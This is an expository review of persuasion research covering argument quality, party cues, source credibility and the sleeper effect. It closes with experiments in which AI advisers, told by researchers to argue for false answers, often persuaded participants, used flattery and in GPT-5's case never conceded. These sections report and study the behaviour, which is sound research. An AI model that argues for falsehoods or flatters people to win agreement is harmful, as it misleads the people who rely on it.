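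The effect of length may not be very dependable. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes an experiment designed to address doubts that participants in earlier studies had really cared about the issue. The highly involved students got a vote on their own final exam questions. Nine arguments of moderate quality had no significant advantage over three. This is only weak evidence against the 1984 result, because the 1984 experiment found an effect of length mainly among people who didn't care about the issue.

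Weak arguments can also make strong ones less persuasive. Early studies had conflicting results, but in a later experiment on the graduation exam, researchers varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments separately. Adding weak ones reduced attitude change. The thoughts participants listed suggest that they were combining favourable and unfavourable reactions.

By Hahn's Bayesian standard, adding weak arguments should not make a reader less confident unless they give some reason to doubt the conclusion. An extra independent argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should always make a reader slightly more confident. But a reader who averages the strength of the arguments, instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios, will become less confident when a weak argument is added to strong ones. Readers may also become less confident because they infer that an advocate who uses bad arguments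 has few good ones, which is sometimes a fair inference. One poor argument in a researcher's "strong" set may therefore spoil the comparison.

### How well the findings hold up

The same interaction appears with topics other than university exam policies. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments for a product, endorsed by sports stars or ordinary citizens. Argument quality had more effect on students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorser had more effect on students who weren't.

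Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis combined 134 effects from experiments that varied argument quality and how people processed the message. Simply Psychology reports that strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people were thinking hard, as the model predicts. This is much better evidence than any single experiment with 18 students per condition. But most of the support for the model comes from students reading one message about something like a campus policy. Real political arguments go on for months, and combining many of these studies doesn't remove that difference.

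Carpenter also found that the effect was weaker in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message. Perhaps people who have just written down an opinion are reluctant to contradict it. A study of opinion change would normally use this design, as the imagined experiment on eating meat did, so its effect should be smaller than in the classic experiments.

Stiff (1985), in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, had asked the more basic question of why someone should have to choose between thinking about the arguments and noticing who is speaking. A person who cares a great deal could put in more effort and do both. Stiff took this idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who proposed in his theory of attention that people's mental capacity expands with the demands on it.

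Stiff's own meta-analysis partly supported this view. The more involved people were, the more the evidence in a message affected them. The effect of the source's credibility also rose with involvement, up to a point, and then fell. If that is right, the people most open to a trusted speaker may be those who care moderately about an issue, not those who barely care. But this result comes from comparing different studies, and those with more involved participants may have differed in other ways too. Stiff's objection also applies better to a strict choice between two routes than to Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 version of the model, in which the relative importance of cues falls gradually as people think harder.

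Results have been harder to replicate for a personality trait called *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Cacioppo and Petty built a questionnaire to measure it in 1982, and later found that argument quality had a large effect on people with high scores and little effect on people with low ones. Many Labs 3, a project in which many universities ran the same set of experiments, failed to reproduce this difference. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) replied that the project's procedure was a poor test, and found the difference with a revised one. A retest of the revised procedure at several universities also found the difference, but it was much smaller. The trait probably matters, but not enough for the difference to show up reliably in a small sample.

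It isn't clear whether knowing more about a subject makes people respond more to argument quality. Wood and colleagues found it does. In Stiff's meta-analysis, knowledge made no difference to the effect of evidence. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* reports two experiments in which personal relevance increased the effect of argument quality, but only for people who knew little about the topic. These findings need not contradict each other, because knowledge helps people see what is wrong with an argument but also gives them more material to defend the view they already hold. Which effect is larger could depend on how much they want to keep that view.

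The kind of relevance may also matter. An exam affects students' prospects, while other issues engage people because of their values. Johnson and Eagly argue that researchers in different traditions have measured different things and called them all "involvement".

### Is there really a separate route?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that persuasion is a single process. On their account, the *unimodel*, people always reason from evidence to a conclusion by if-then rules. Someone who thinks "if an expert says something, it's true; an expert says this, so it's true" is reasoning in the same way as someone who thinks "if test scores rise after exams are introduced, exams work; scores rose, so exams work". The only differences are how relevant the evidence is and how much effort it takes to use.

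They back this up with a criticism of the experiments, which Simply Psychology summarises. The arguments were usually long and complicated, and the cues were short and simple. People who weren't trying would respond to whatever was easiest to take in, even if they treated arguments and cues alike. In the 1981 experiment, for example, a student needed only a few seconds to learn that the report came from a school class, but had to listen to a recording to judge its eight arguments.

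A fairer comparison would make the arguments and the information about the source equally difficult to evaluate. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that when source information takes effort to evaluate, such as an expert's CV several pages long, it influences only people who are thinking hard. They also argue that researchers tended to choose cues that were less relevant to the conclusion than the arguments. If an experiment equalises length, difficulty and relevance, they say, the difference between the two routes to persuasion tends to disappear.

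Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model reply that the same information can act as a cue in one situation and as an argument in another. A tired patient might trust a doctor because of the title, and the same patient might study the doctor's credentials before major surgery. This is plausible, but it makes the model harder to test. If researchers can decide after seeing the results which role the title played, almost any result will fit the model. Researchers also rarely measure elaboration directly. When argument quality affects people, researchers often infer that those people were thinking hard, even though hard thinking is supposed to explain that effect.

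On both accounts, people respond to argument quality when they have the motivation and capacity to assess it, so the dispute makes little difference to whether an opinion change was truth-tracking. But the accounts have different implications for reaching people who aren't paying attention. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, a strong one-sentence argument should work on them nearly as well as an expert's name does. A researcher could test this by adding a third version of the exam tape with a single, very clear piece of good evidence.

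### When one correct argument wins

People's reasoning looks much better on some problems. Suppose Anna is looking at Ben, and Ben is looking at Carla. Anna is married and Carla isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Many people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Ben is married. The answer is yes. If Ben is married, he is looking at Carla, who isn't, and if he is unmarried, Anna is looking at him.

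The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has used group problem-solving to argue that people are good at recognising a correct argument, even one they would not have thought of themselves. In work he published with Trouche and Sander in 2014, one correct argument could persuade a group.

Groups are useful for testing whether people respond to good arguments. Suppose one person in five can solve a puzzle alone, and a researcher puts people into groups of five at random. If a correct argument always persuades the group, a group will succeed whenever it has at least one solver, which happens 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If groups simply go with the majority, they need at least three solvers, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. If groups succeed far more often than that, the researcher can rule out a plain majority vote, although groups might also be following whoever seems most confident.

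The puzzle is an unusually easy case because anyone can check the argument in their head, and if it passes, its conclusion must be true. In the earlier formula, both r (the chance of siding with the better argument) and t (the chance that the better argument is on the true side) are therefore close to one. Nobody can check in their head whether an exam raised grades at Duke, so someone who is excellent at checking the puzzle argument might do no better than the Nijmegen students at judging the exam claim.

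Research on message design is also less encouraging. Meta-analyses of many kinds of changes to persuasive messages generally find that a given change makes little difference on average. Researchers often respond that a change can have a larger effect than the average in the right circumstances. This could be true, but then the same change might help on one topic and do harm on another.

Suppose that using statistics instead of examples makes messages more persuasive by an average of 0.1 standard deviations, and that the true effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the effects follow a bell curve, statistics would make messages less persuasive on about 31 per cent of topics. A researcher therefore couldn't learn much about the effect on one topic from an experiment on another.

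This doesn't contradict the finding that involved people prefer strong arguments, because many design choices have little to do with how well an argument supports its conclusion. Petty and Cacioppo also pretested their strong and weak messages, so these were bound to differ more than two messages that a researcher had altered by a fixed rule. The safest way to test truth-tracking is to write strong and weak arguments on a dozen or more topics and see how much the results vary between topics.

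### A number for argument sensitivity

Studies use different scales and different topics, so it helps to have one number that says how much of an opinion change depended on the arguments being good. Let s be the average shift after strong arguments and w the average shift after weak ones, both compared with a control group. Then

argument sensitivity = 1 − w/s.

In the earlier example about eating meat, strong arguments moved opinion by 10 points and weak ones by 3, so argument sensitivity was 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Weak arguments would have produced 30 per cent of the 10-point change, and the other 70 per cent depended on argument quality. Sensitivity would have been 0 if weak arguments had moved opinion as much as strong ones, and 1 if they had not moved it at all.

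A perfect reasoner wouldn't score 1, however, because most weak arguments provide some evidence. In the earlier Bayesian example, the reader who started 50 per cent sure should gain 30 percentage points of confidence from the strong argument and about 4.5 from the weak one, which gives an argument sensitivity of 0.85. A group that scored 1 on the same arguments would be giving the weak one too little weight.

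The same example shows an advantage of using a ratio. The gap between the two arguments' effects was much smaller for the reader who started out 90 per cent sure, but that reader's argument sensitivity is 0.79 (1 − 1.5/7.3), close to the other reader's 0.85.

But the ratio goes badly wrong when s is small, as the 1981 experiment demonstrates. Subtracting the −0.18 of the students who heard no tape gives these figures:

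| | Shift after strong arguments | Shift after weak arguments | Argument sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, Commission | 0.82 | −0.20 | 1.24 |
| Next year, school class | 0.79 | −0.40 | 1.51 |
| In ten years, Commission | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| In ten years, school class | 0.06 | −0.46 | 8.67 |

The third row makes sense, because students who had no stake in the exam and thought the report came from experts agreed with it nearly as much when its arguments were bad. The fourth row is nonsense. It makes students who had no stake and thought the report came from a school class by far the most sensitive to argument quality. This happened because the formula divides by the shift that strong arguments produced, which was only 0.06 for these students. That shift comes from comparing two groups of about 18, where the margin of error is around 0.6. If it had been −0.06 instead, their argument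 sensitivity would have been −6.67.

Averaging the groups doesn't solve the problem, because opposite effects can cancel out. In the two ten-year groups, whose members had no stake in the outcome, weak arguments seemed to raise support when they came from the Commission and lower it by about the same amount when they came from the school class. When these groups are combined, strong arguments moved opinion by 0.32 and weak ones by −0.015, for an argument sensitivity of 1.05, which looks close to ideal. Researchers should therefore calculate argument sensitivity separately for each source before combining the groups.

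Even a large study can have this problem. In the example about meat, with 400 people in each group, the argument sensitivity of 0.7 has a margin of error of about ±0.2. If the shifts had been a tenth as large, 1 point and 0.3 points, the sensitivity would still be 0.7, but measuring it as precisely would take a hundred times as many people.

Another problem is that argument sensitivity is above 1 in the first two rows of the table. This is because weak arguments seemed to backfire, leaving students less favourable to the exam than those who had heard nothing. None of these drops was statistically significant on its own, and the comparison group was weak because the researchers recruited it about two years after the main experiment. But weak arguments can backfire, as the one about anxious students did in the earlier example. With the figures used there, argument sensitivity is 1 − (−5)/10,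 or 1.5. The extra 0.5 arises because the weak argument favours the opposite side, not because it supports the same side less well.

Backfiring can also be reasonable when the argument contains no reason against the conclusion. Someone who hears a well-funded campaign offer only anecdotes may conclude that it had no evidence. Researchers therefore can't tell from a number above 1 alone whether people misjudged the arguments, and should look at the thoughts that participants wrote down before interpreting it.

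For these reasons, a study should publish s and w alongside the ratio, and should omit the ratio when the margin of error around s extends close to zero. The difference, s − w, is still usable then. It also doesn't depend on the control group, so the two-year delay in the 1981 experiment doesn't affect it.

A group can score high on argument sensitivity for reasons other than good judgement. In an experiment by Briñol and Petty (2003), described by Simply Psychology, people listened to arguments about campus identity cards while nodding or shaking their heads, supposedly to test whether their headphones were comfortable. Nodding made strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less persuasive. The researchers argue that nodding made people more confident in their own thoughts, whether those were favourable or not. Nodding could therefore raise a group's argument sensitivity without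 making its members better at spotting flaws.

Argument sensitivity also depends on how the researcher weakened the arguments. The Nijmegen students liked the exam equally well whether or not its promised benefits had good support. If the text moved their opinions at all, their argument sensitivity was about 0. The same students might have scored well above 1 if the weak version had said the exam would make them more anxious. Readers therefore can't tell much from a reported sensitivity of 0.7 unless they have seen both sets of arguments.

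## Separating the argument from its source

People usually encounter an argument together with its source. Suppose a professor of nutrition argues carefully that people should eat less meat, and a celebrity argues the same thing carelessly. If the professor persuades more people, the difference could come from her evidence or her title. Researchers can separate the two by pairing each argument with each speaker and presenting each of the four combinations to a different group, as the 1981 experiment did with the Carnegie Commission and the school class.

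The four groups can produce quite different patterns. The figures below are invented shifts in opinion, in points, compared with a control group.

| | Professor, strong argument | Professor, weak argument | Celebrity, strong argument | Celebrity, weak argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 12 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Trust replaces argument | 12 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Trust amplifies argument | 14 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

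In the first row, a better argument adds 7 points whoever gives it, and having the professor give the argument adds 4 points regardless of its quality. In the second row, people take the professor's word for it, so a better argument adds 7 points when the celebrity gives it but only 1 when she does. In the third row, people believe the evidence she reports and doubt the celebrity's, so a better argument adds 11 points when she gives it and 2 when he does. The averages alone would show that the professor was more persuasive in all three rows, but not that trusting her made people less responsive to argument quality in the second and more responsive in the third.

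A complete design also includes people who learn which side the speaker is on but hear no argument. The change in their opinions measures the effect of the endorsement alone.

### Party labels against policy content

Many experiments of this kind use *party cues*, which tell people where a political party or its leader stands. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave strongly liberal and strongly conservative students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. A generous version of the plan paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, with full medical insurance, food stamps and a guaranteed job at the end. A stringent version paid $250 a month and stopped for good after a year and a half. Both versions were more extreme than almost any real programme. Half the students read that 95 per cent of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the plan and only 10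 per cent of Republicans did, and the other half read the reverse.

The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| | Generous plan | Stringent plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 5.70 |
| Liberals, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, Democrats in favour | 2.38 | 3.00 |
| Conservatives, Republicans in favour | 6.13 | 4.86 |

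Support from their own party raised the liberals' ratings of a plan by 2.3 points and the conservatives' by 2.8. Generous benefits raised the liberals' ratings by only about 0.4 points, and the conservatives also slightly preferred the generous plan. The students had noticed what the plans said, however. They tended to rate a plan higher when it was backed by a party that would normally oppose it, such as Republicans backing generous benefits.

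In a second experiment, liberals who read about the plan with no party cue preferred the generous version to the stringent one, 4.75 to 3.31. Others read that Democrats supported the stringent version or that Republicans supported the generous one, and they preferred the stringent version, 5.00 to 3.20. Cohen concluded that students who had a party cue "gave no weight to objective policy content".

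The second experiment can't show this by itself. If content still counted for its full 1.44 points and party counted for 3.24, the stringent plan would have come out 1.80 points ahead, which is what happened. The first experiment is better evidence because it used every combination of party and plan. But it had only about nine students per combination, so the liberals' 0.4 points has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 either way. Content probably counted for less when students had a party cue, but it may still have had some effect.

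Cohen's third experiment gives little support to the obvious explanation, that students who knew their party's position stopped reading carefully. Conservatives who had party cues remembered 9.8 details of the plans on average, and those who had none remembered 10.1. The fourth experiment suggests instead that the cue changed what students thought the policy was. Liberals read about a job-training programme for people on welfare, and some also learned that Democrats opposed it. Those who learned this rated the programme 3.67, and 71 per cent of them wrote an editorial against it, while the others rated it 4.97. The liberals who knew of the opposition were more likely to assume that the programme offered menial jobs at the minimum wage, while the others were more likely to imagine good training and good pay.

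Half the students in the fourth experiment read a version of the report with scientific evidence that the programme worked. They rated its arguments equally strong whether or not Democrats opposed the programme, but the opposition still lowered their support. This is weak evidence because each group had only about a dozen students, but it suggests that people can recognise a good argument and still not be persuaded by it.

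The students did not think their party had influenced them. In the first experiment, when they rated how much different factors had contributed to their opinion, they gave the plan's details 5.71 out of 7 and "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" 3.25. If people are this bad at knowing what influenced them, asking AI users whether the arguments changed their minds can't replace an experiment.

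The report in Cohen's study quoted politicians, so it mixed party cues with arguments. One Democrat, for example, said the plan would lighten the burden on the poor. Cohen therefore ran a smaller study of 29 liberals without any quotations. Learning that Democrats opposed the generous plan lowered its rating from 5.20 to 4.07, so the party's position mattered even without its arguments.

### Whether cues drown out arguments

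Later experiments found more evidence that content matters. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), the political scientist John Bullock gave people substantial information about a policy as well as party cues. The information affected their attitudes at least as much as the cues did. He pointed out that people rarely have much information of this kind, so party cues may have more influence than content in ordinary life because people have little else to go on.

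A more recent study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, described in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), fits this explanation. Clear information about policies made people less likely to follow party cues, but encouraging them to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. General encouragement may be too vague to help, even if a specific question would, such as what else could have raised grades at Duke.

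Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) ran a much larger test, with 24 political issues and 48 messages, which they describe in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. The researchers surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020, according to an article by Tappin and Rand for MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy. Each person gave an opinion on five of the issues. Before giving each opinion, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For example, a Trump voter might read that Trump had endorsed waterboarding terrorist suspects, that a Senate report had found such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence, or both.

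The leaders' positions often moved people more than the messages did, but the messages worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed as on people who didn't. Suppose a message moves Trump voters 4 points against waterboarding, and learning Trump's view moves them 6 points in favour. If the effects are separate, voters who get both will end up 2 points closer to Trump's view, even though the message has had its full effect. Rand told MIT Sloan that if party loyalty distorts how people process opposing messages, the distortion seems to be minor or uncommon. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis and ran further checks, and the results held.

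Much of the apparent conflict with Cohen disappears once the two questions are separated. Cohen's most striking result is that party can outweigh content, and Tappin and colleagues also found that leaders often outweighed messages. The two studies disagree about whether a cue makes people less responsive to content. On that point, Tappin and colleagues' study deserves more weight because it collected about 25,000 opinions, while Cohen's first experiment had 72 usable participants.

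Several other differences could also matter:

- **The people.** Cohen chose students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare. Tappin and colleagues surveyed people who had voted for Trump or Biden, a much broader group.
- **The cue.** Cohen's students read that a party was almost unanimous, usually with quotations explaining why. The later study gave the leader's position without the talking points that partisan media would supply.
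- **The issue.** Cohen's plan was new to everyone, so students could fill in the details to suit their party. Voters already had views on waterboarding, and some already knew Trump's. For them, the group that saw only the message had in effect seen the cue as well, which would hide any loss of responsiveness.

The large study is also limited as a test of truth-tracking because it compared seeing a message with seeing none, and didn't compare good arguments with bad ones. The results would have looked the same if weak arguments had moved partisans just as far.

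Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, did vary argument strength, although they chose their strong and weak arguments by pretest, which brings problems. Participants read arguments about oil drilling or immigration and were told where the parties stood. When the parties were only moderately divided, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When the parties were sharply polarised, people tended to follow their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they felt more confident in their opinions.

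The United States was polarised in 2021, so polarisation alone can't explain why Tappin and colleagues found no loss of responsiveness. The number of arguments may explain the result. Druckman's participants could see arguments on both sides, and a party cue could help them decide which to accept. Someone who reads only one message has no rival argument to prefer. An experiment could test this by giving people a leader's position and then either one argument or two opposing ones. It would need strong and weak versions of each argument.

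### Credibility, and what happens when people forget the source

Outside politics, researchers usually vary how expert or trustworthy a speaker seems. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed an article about atomic submarines, for example, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The credible sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later their advantage had disappeared. Chanthika Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of research found that credible sources are usually more persuasive.

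A 2010 meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel found that people who couldn't or wouldn't think hard relied on a source's credibility only if they had no existing attitude to the topic. This could be another reason party mattered so much with Cohen's invented plan.

In the *sleeper effect*, a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. One explanation is that people remember the argument after they stop connecting it with its source. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found that the effect was larger when the argument and the reason to distrust it had both made a strong impression at first. It was also larger when people learned about the source after the message, and when they were able and willing to think about the message.

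A correction that comes after an AI conversation meets the condition about timing. Suppose someone reads an AI system's argument that pigs suffer on farms, finds it convincing, and then learns that the system invented the main study. They might drop the belief that day but hold it again a month later, having forgotten why they dropped it. An experiment that measured opinion only on that first day would count the correction as successful. So researchers should measure opinion again after several weeks and ask what people remember about the source.

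The sleeper effect also makes careful thought seem a less reliable protection against being misled. People who think hard about an argument remember more of it, which is useful if the argument was good but risky if it rested on a fabrication, because they may forget the correction and still remember the argument.

### When trusting the source is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, so following the source can be a way of responding to reasons, though it has so far looked like a failure to do so. Townspeople in the earlier dam example ignore the evidence if they vote with the speaker they like best, but they use it if they trust the engineers because engineers have usually been right about dams.

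Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, bring sources into the Bayesian account of argument quality. On this account, how much someone should change their mind depends on the evidence and on the reliability of whoever reports it, and the two interact. A simple version shows how. Let a be the chance that the evidence would exist if the claim were true, b the chance that it would exist if the claim were false, and ρ the chance that the source is reliable. A reliable source reports the evidence only if it exists. An unreliable one makes the same report regardless. The likelihood ratio of hearing the report is then

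[ρa + (1 − ρ)] / [ρb + (1 − ρ)].

If ρ is 1, the likelihood ratio is a/b, the strength of the evidence. If ρ is 0, the ratio is 1 and the report is worthless, however good the evidence sounds. The earlier exam arguments had likelihood ratios of 4 (0.6/0.15) and 1.2 (0.6/0.5). A reader who starts 50 per cent sure that the exam works should end up as follows.

| Chance that the source is reliable | Confidence after strong argument | Confidence after weak argument | Gap |
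|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0% | 54.5% | 25.5 points |
| 90% | 73.1% | 53.8% | 19.4 points |
| 50% | 58.2% | 51.6% | 6.6 points |
| 10% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 0.9 points |

A perfectly rational reader who distrusts the source will therefore seem almost indifferent to argument quality. Researchers who find a small gap between responses to strong and weak arguments should check whether people believed the speaker before concluding that those people missed the flaws. Argument sensitivity falls less, from 0.85 in the top row to about 0.78 in the bottom row, but shifts as small as those in the bottom row would be very hard to measure.

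In this version of the model, trust increases the effect of argument quality. But people can also reasonably rely on trust instead of argument. If a panel of engineers has read every report on the dam and declared it unsafe, a resident learns little by reading one of those reports herself. Her opinion should depend almost entirely on the panel, so she would look like someone who doesn't care about arguments.

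The same reasoning makes Cohen's students look more sensible. Suppose Democrats would support a generous welfare plan 90 per cent of the time if it was well designed and 70 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Their support would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If they would support a stringent plan 40 per cent of the time if it was well designed and 10 per cent otherwise, the ratio would be 4. An unexpected endorsement is therefore better evidence than a predictable one, which is one possible explanation for why students rated plans higher when the supporters were a surprise. A liberal could also reasonably guess that a job-training programme has a hidden defect if Democrats oppose it.

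The philosopher Neil Levy takes this defence further in *Bad Beliefs* (2021). He argues that people who reject climate science, for example, are often responding rationally to the evidence they have about whom to trust. Like most people who accept climate science, they can't check the models themselves, so they defer to sources that seem competent and well-intentioned. Levy blames bad beliefs mostly on a polluted information environment, in which unreliable sources look like reliable ones, and he would rather clean it up than train people to reason on their own.

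Cohen's students pose a difficulty for this defence. If they were treating their party's position as evidence, we might expect them to have mentioned it, but they denied that it had much influence. Levy could answer that people weigh many cues without being aware of it, much as they judge distance without knowing how. This may be right, but then the students' reports can't show whether they were weighing the cues well.

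Rational deference doesn't guarantee true beliefs. Someone who always follows an adviser will be right as often as the adviser is. If they would have followed a bad adviser just as readily, they were lucky to have a good one, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. An opinion change based on trust can still track the truth, but only if people would have trusted the source less had it been less accurate.

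### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this directly in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. The questions were hard enough that participants got about half right.

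Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the main conditions the adviser was an AI system that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record of being right every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

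| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. They trusted the always-right adviser more than the never-right one, but 61 per cent still followed an adviser that had misled them all four times. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched anyway, because they felt unsure about the last question. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference.

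The third experiment, with 420 students, made switching much harder. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the correct answer that the student had been most confident of (95 per cent on average). This experiment also randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, which the first two could not do because they ran at different times. With feedback, the always-right adviser won 67 per cent of these arguments and the never-right adviser 21 per cent. Without feedback, the never-right adviser won 48 per cent and the always-right adviser 38 per cent. This difference is not statistically significant, so it gives no reason to think that being wrong made the adviser more persuasive.

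In the third experiment, the researchers arranged for the adviser to be wrong, so every student who switched gave up a correct answer for a false one, including the 67 per cent who followed an adviser with a perfect record. Switching may still have been reasonable given what the students knew. A standard rule in probability theory implies that someone with no initial idea of an adviser's reliability should expect it to be right about five times in six after it has been right four times out of four. Across the experiments, participants were wrong on 45 per cent of the answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence, so even a confident answer had only a 55 per cent chance of being right. That chance falls to about 20 per cent once such an adviser disagrees, which made switching the better bet.

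By the same calculation, participants should have become *more* confident when an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row disagreed with them. With feedback, they adjusted their trust in the right direction, but not far enough.

Participants often had doubts without acting on them. In the first experiment, they rated the never-right adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice. In the second, without feedback, students could tell that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they followed all three equally. They also resisted false claims more than true ones in the early conversations. They seem to have concluded that a particular claim was wrong, but not that its source was unreliable.

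Trust in the AI mostly started high and fell when people learned of its mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out cautious and gain trust as the AI proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, which used American adults, the AI won 83 per cent of first-round disagreements, before it had a track record, while human advisers won 50 per cent.

Part of the third experiment adds the missing group, which gets an endorsement without an argument. These students saw only a message from an "LLM Assistant" that gave an answer it said was correct, without reasons. These hints persuaded 17 per cent of students overall, against 42 per cent for conversations. The adviser's record affected hints too. When students had feedback, 25 per cent followed the source that was always right and 6 per cent followed the one that was never right. People were therefore responding to something in the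 conversations beyond the fact that an AI had taken a side. But what persuaded them wasn't a sound argument for a true conclusion, because the AI was defending false answers in these final conversations.

The human advisers in the fourth experiment were other participants, and a perfect record barely helped them, possibly because they explained things badly. Even when defending the true answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, such as that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". The AI did so in about 5 per cent. A bad explanation may make listeners distrust someone they have just learned was right.

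### When truth has an advantage

People without feedback could still protect themselves if true claims were easier to argue for. The *truth advantage* is the shift in opinion that an adviser produces by arguing for the true answer, minus the shift it produces by arguing for the false one. An adviser that persuades 80 per cent of people when it argues for the true answer and 60 per cent when it argues for the false one has a truth advantage of 20 percentage points.

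In the first experiment's final conversations, the AI was slightly more successful with false answers (82 per cent) than with true ones (76 per cent), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues also combined the experiments, using only conversations in which the truth of the claim was independent of the adviser's record. There, the AI was more successful with true answers (81 per cent) than with false ones (71 per cent). This advantage depended heavily on how confident people had been.

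| Participant's initial confidence | Switched when the AI argued for the truth | Switched when the AI argued for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

These are estimates from a statistical model fitted to all the conversations. Confidence made people who were right much harder to move, but it made less difference to people who were wrong. Perhaps people who are confident and right usually know something that helps them spot a bad argument, while people who are confident and wrong have less knowledge to draw on. People who are unsure are the most likely to ask an AI, and for them truth had almost no advantage.

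The advantage also seems to depend on conversation. In the early rounds of the third experiment, when people saw bare hints without feedback, true hints were no more persuasive than false ones. This suggests that something about defending a falsehood at length helped people recognize it as false, and that the advantage did not come only from true answers seeming more plausible.

However, part of the advantage may come from the AI and not from the truth. The AI would have given the true answer without instructions, so it may simply argue better for what it would have said anyway. It also sometimes gave up arguing for the false answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and reaches a certain size on day 10, was half that size. The right answer is day 9 and the false answer was day 5, which the AI abandoned in 54 per cent of these conversations. Removing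 conversations in which the AI gave up from the combined data left the overall truth advantage just short of statistical significance, but made it depend more strongly on confidence.

Newer systems may be less likely to concede. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fourth used GPT-5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 had conceded on the same questions in 4.6 per cent of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer.

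In the fourth experiment, human advisers won 65 per cent of final conversations when they argued for true answers and 33 per cent when they argued for false ones. The AI won 78 and 63 per cent respectively. The truth advantage was larger for humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. Humans' advantage was greatest when they had to argue against the answer they had originally given, perhaps because people are bad at defending what they think is false. This may protect listeners from false answers, and an adviser that defends any position equally well would remove that protection.

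Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not. Persuasion succeeded more often when the adviser flattered the participant, even when the flattery came in the adviser's first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, however, so it may not have caused the success.

These experiments used puzzles with definite answers and did not pay participants for getting them right. Participants also had five conversations in one sitting, whereas people may use the same assistant for years. People would probably hold on to their views about politics or ethics more firmly. But they would also have less chance of finding out that their adviser had been wrong, and in these experiments trust followed accuracy because participants got feedback.

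### Labelling AI arguments

Labeling a message as AI-written is one way to help people use information about its source. An experiment on labels keeps the text the same and changes only the stated author, so any difference in response comes from what people think of the source.

Elise Karinshak and colleagues (2023) did this with pro-vaccination messages, some of them written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. People preferred messages whose labels did not name an AI as the author. But disliking a source may not make people resist its arguments. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI had written the arguments, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Nearly all the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change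 how much the arguments shifted their views.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment did not label advisers as human or AI, but 94 per cent of the people who talked to the AI guessed that it was one, and it was still more persuasive than the humans. People who talked to humans were about evenly split on whether their adviser was an AI, and their guesses made no clear difference to whether they switched.

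If AI systems and human experts are equally reliable on a subject, labelling an argument as AI-written shouldn't make it less persuasive. The label identifies the kind of author, but readers need to know how often that author is right. Jones and colleagues knew of no earlier study of AI persuasion that had systematically varied the system's stated or observed accuracy, and their own study varied only observed accuracy. A useful next experiment would put the same argument under labels such as "right on 95 per cent of past questions like this" and "right on 55 per cent", and test whether people who get no other feedback adjust their trust by the right amount.

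## Separating the argument from its repetition

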